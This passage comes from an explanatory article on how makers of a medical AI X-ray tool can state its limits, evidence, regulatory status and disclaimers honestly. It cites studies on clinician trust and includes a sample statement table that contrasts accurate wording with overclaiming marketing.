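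The experiments measured trust, not whether it was warranted. The device was imaginary, no one's health was at stake, and 78% of participants who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Still, the results give makers a practical reason to explain technical limits in terms of their consequences. For example, "Nobody has checked whether this works at your hospital" is easier for a patient to act on than "Internal validation only", which will probably mean little to them.

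The result for oversight also needs care, because many patients will feel reassured if a consent form tells them that a radiologist will check the tool's output. The hospital then has to make sure the check happens, including on nights and weekends. Zhu and colleagues warn that patients' trust in their doctors can inflate their expectations of AI.

### What clinicians do with a warning

There is less direct evidence about clinicians. The most relevant experiments tested labels, explanations and probabilities shown with individual cases rather than a printed statement of a tool's limits. Their results are not very encouraging.

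In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under either label.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. In the study, 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. With added images that highlighted what the model had responded to, the fall was 9.1 points, a difference that could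 be due to chance.

Showing uncertainty for each case may work better, but it doesn't always. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues found that doctors made better diagnoses when the software showed a probability for each possible diagnosis, while some other displays did not help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists a model's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, but this did not improve their assessments on average. The predictions helped when the model was confident and tended to do harm when it was uncertain, so the radiologists apparently did not ignore even a probability of 50%.

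Constant warnings also tend to be ignored, as hospitals have seen with prescribing software. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unhelpful, so overriding them was often reasonable. An "AI can make mistakes" pop-up on every X-ray would be equally unhelpful, and radiologists would soon start dismissing it.

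Most of these experiments used archived images or written cases, and a well-designed warning in a real department might do better. For now, a maker should not rely on a written limit to prevent errors in clinical use. If the tool has not been tested on children, the software should refuse to process a child's X-ray, because this works even when nobody remembers the instructions. The written statement is most useful earlier, when a committee has time to read it and can still reject the tool.

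### Authorisation and disclaimers

A maker can mislead people by truthfully saying that a regulator has authorised its device. In the survey, this was the most persuasive item for trust, yet most AI devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier product. Patients are unlikely to know this, and busy hospital managers may not think about it.

The simplest remedy is to state the basis of the authorisation wherever the authorisation is mentioned. If the FDA cleared the X-ray tool through the 510(k) route, its leaflet could say: "The FDA cleared this software because tests on stored X-rays showed that it was as safe and effective as a similar product. Nobody has tested whether patients get treatment sooner." A maker that includes the second sentence will be at a disadvantage if competitors leave it out, which is a good reason for buyers to ask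 every maker whether its product has been tested for this.

Some disclaimers excuse a claim the evidence doesn't support. For example, a level 4 advertisement might read "Finds 95% of collapsed lungs", with a footnote that says "Based on internal data. Not for diagnostic use." The footnote is accurate, but most people will remember the headline. The maker can check for this problem by reading the claim without its disclaimer. If the evidence doesn't support the claim on its own, the maker should rewrite it rather than enlarge the footnote. The maker could instead write "Found 95 of 100 collapsed lungs in stored X-rays from our own hospital", which tells readers where the images came from without a footnote.

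The disclaimer "clinicians remain responsible for all decisions" is more problematic. It may be legally correct, and a radiologist should read every X-ray that this tool processes. But if the maker also advertises that the tool saves radiologists time, the disclaimer requires them to do the work that the tool was advertised to remove. The settlement with Pieces noted that physicians and other staff were meant to rely on its products, and a company can't reasonably blame customers for relying on a product it sold for that purpose.

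Disclaimers are worth keeping when they change what someone does. A hospital that reads "Not tested on portable scanners" knows which images to leave out, but nobody would act differently after reading "Results may vary."

### A model statement for the X-ray tool

The second column below is a one-page statement for the pneumothorax tool at level 5, before any authorisation. The third shows how a marketing department might overstate the same evidence. The details are invented.

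| Item | Model statement | Overclaiming version | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Level 5 of 9 on the clinical scale of Fleuren and colleagues. Tested only on stored X-rays. | "TRL 5: clinically validated in three hospitals" | Names no scale and suggests that the hospitals used the tool |
| Intended use | Flags suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those images first. | "Diagnoses collapsed lung on any chest X-ray" | Adds a function, patients and settings that nobody has tested |
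| Authorisation | None. Not for use in patient care outside an approved study. | "FDA submission under way" | Borrows the regulator's authority before it has decided anything |
| Data tested | 6,300 X-rays taken between 2022 and 2025 at three hospitals that supplied no training data. 300 showed a pneumothorax, 120 of them without a chest drain. | "Proven on thousands of real patients" | Hides the fact that only 300 X-rays could test sensitivity |
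| Results, with 95% confidence intervals | Found 102 of 120 collapsed lungs without a drain (85%; 78% to 90%) and 270 of all 300 (90%; 86% to 93%). Raised no alert on 5,700 of 6,000 clear X-rays (95%; 94.4% to 95.5%). Where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, about one alert in four would be right. | "95% accurate" | Correct, but a tool that never raised an alert would also score 95% on these X-rays |
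| Men and women | Found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in men and 90 of 100 in women (90% each). Sensitivity in women could still be about 8 points lower. | "Free from bias" | Treats finding no difference as proof that there is none, and ignores every other group |
| Untested | Live X-rays, portable scanners, patients under 18, radiologists' response to alerts, and whether patients get treatment sooner. | "Speeds up life-saving treatment. Results may vary." | Claims a benefit that nobody has measured, then adds a disclaimer with no content |
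| Who must check | A radiologist must read every X-ray, whatever the tool's output. In silent running, a named radiologist reviews disagreements the same day. | "Clinicians remain responsible for all decisions" | Assigns blame without explaining what to check or when |
| Conditions for stopping the next study (silent running) | The tool misses 15 or more of the first 50 collapsed lungs without a drain, fails to process more than 2% of X-rays in any week, or delays the hospital's images. | "Continuously monitored for safety" | Gives no threshold, and no hospital is running the tool yet |
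| Version and date | Version 2.0, with the alert threshold fixed before the test. Dated 5 December 2026. No longer valid if the maker changes the model or threshold. | "Powered by our latest AI" | Nobody can tell which version produced the results |

Most of the overclaiming version is based on real testing. The company did test thousands of images, and 5,970 of the 6,300 results (94.8%) were correct.

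The stopping rule should be based on a calculation, or it could stop good tools or let bad ones continue. If the tool's true sensitivity for patients without a drain is 85%, it has about a 0.5% chance of missing 15 or more of 50 cases. If its true sensitivity is 60%, the chance is about 95%. The rule is less likely to catch a moderate fall, such as to 75%, so the investigators should report the final sensitivity with its interval even if the study runs to the end.

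The maker should revise the page after every study, including those with poor results. Silent running would move the tool to level 6, and the maker would replace "live X-rays" in the list of untested conditions with a result. If a regulator authorised version 2.0 in the meantime, the maker would change the authorisation row but not the results, the level or the rest of the untested list.
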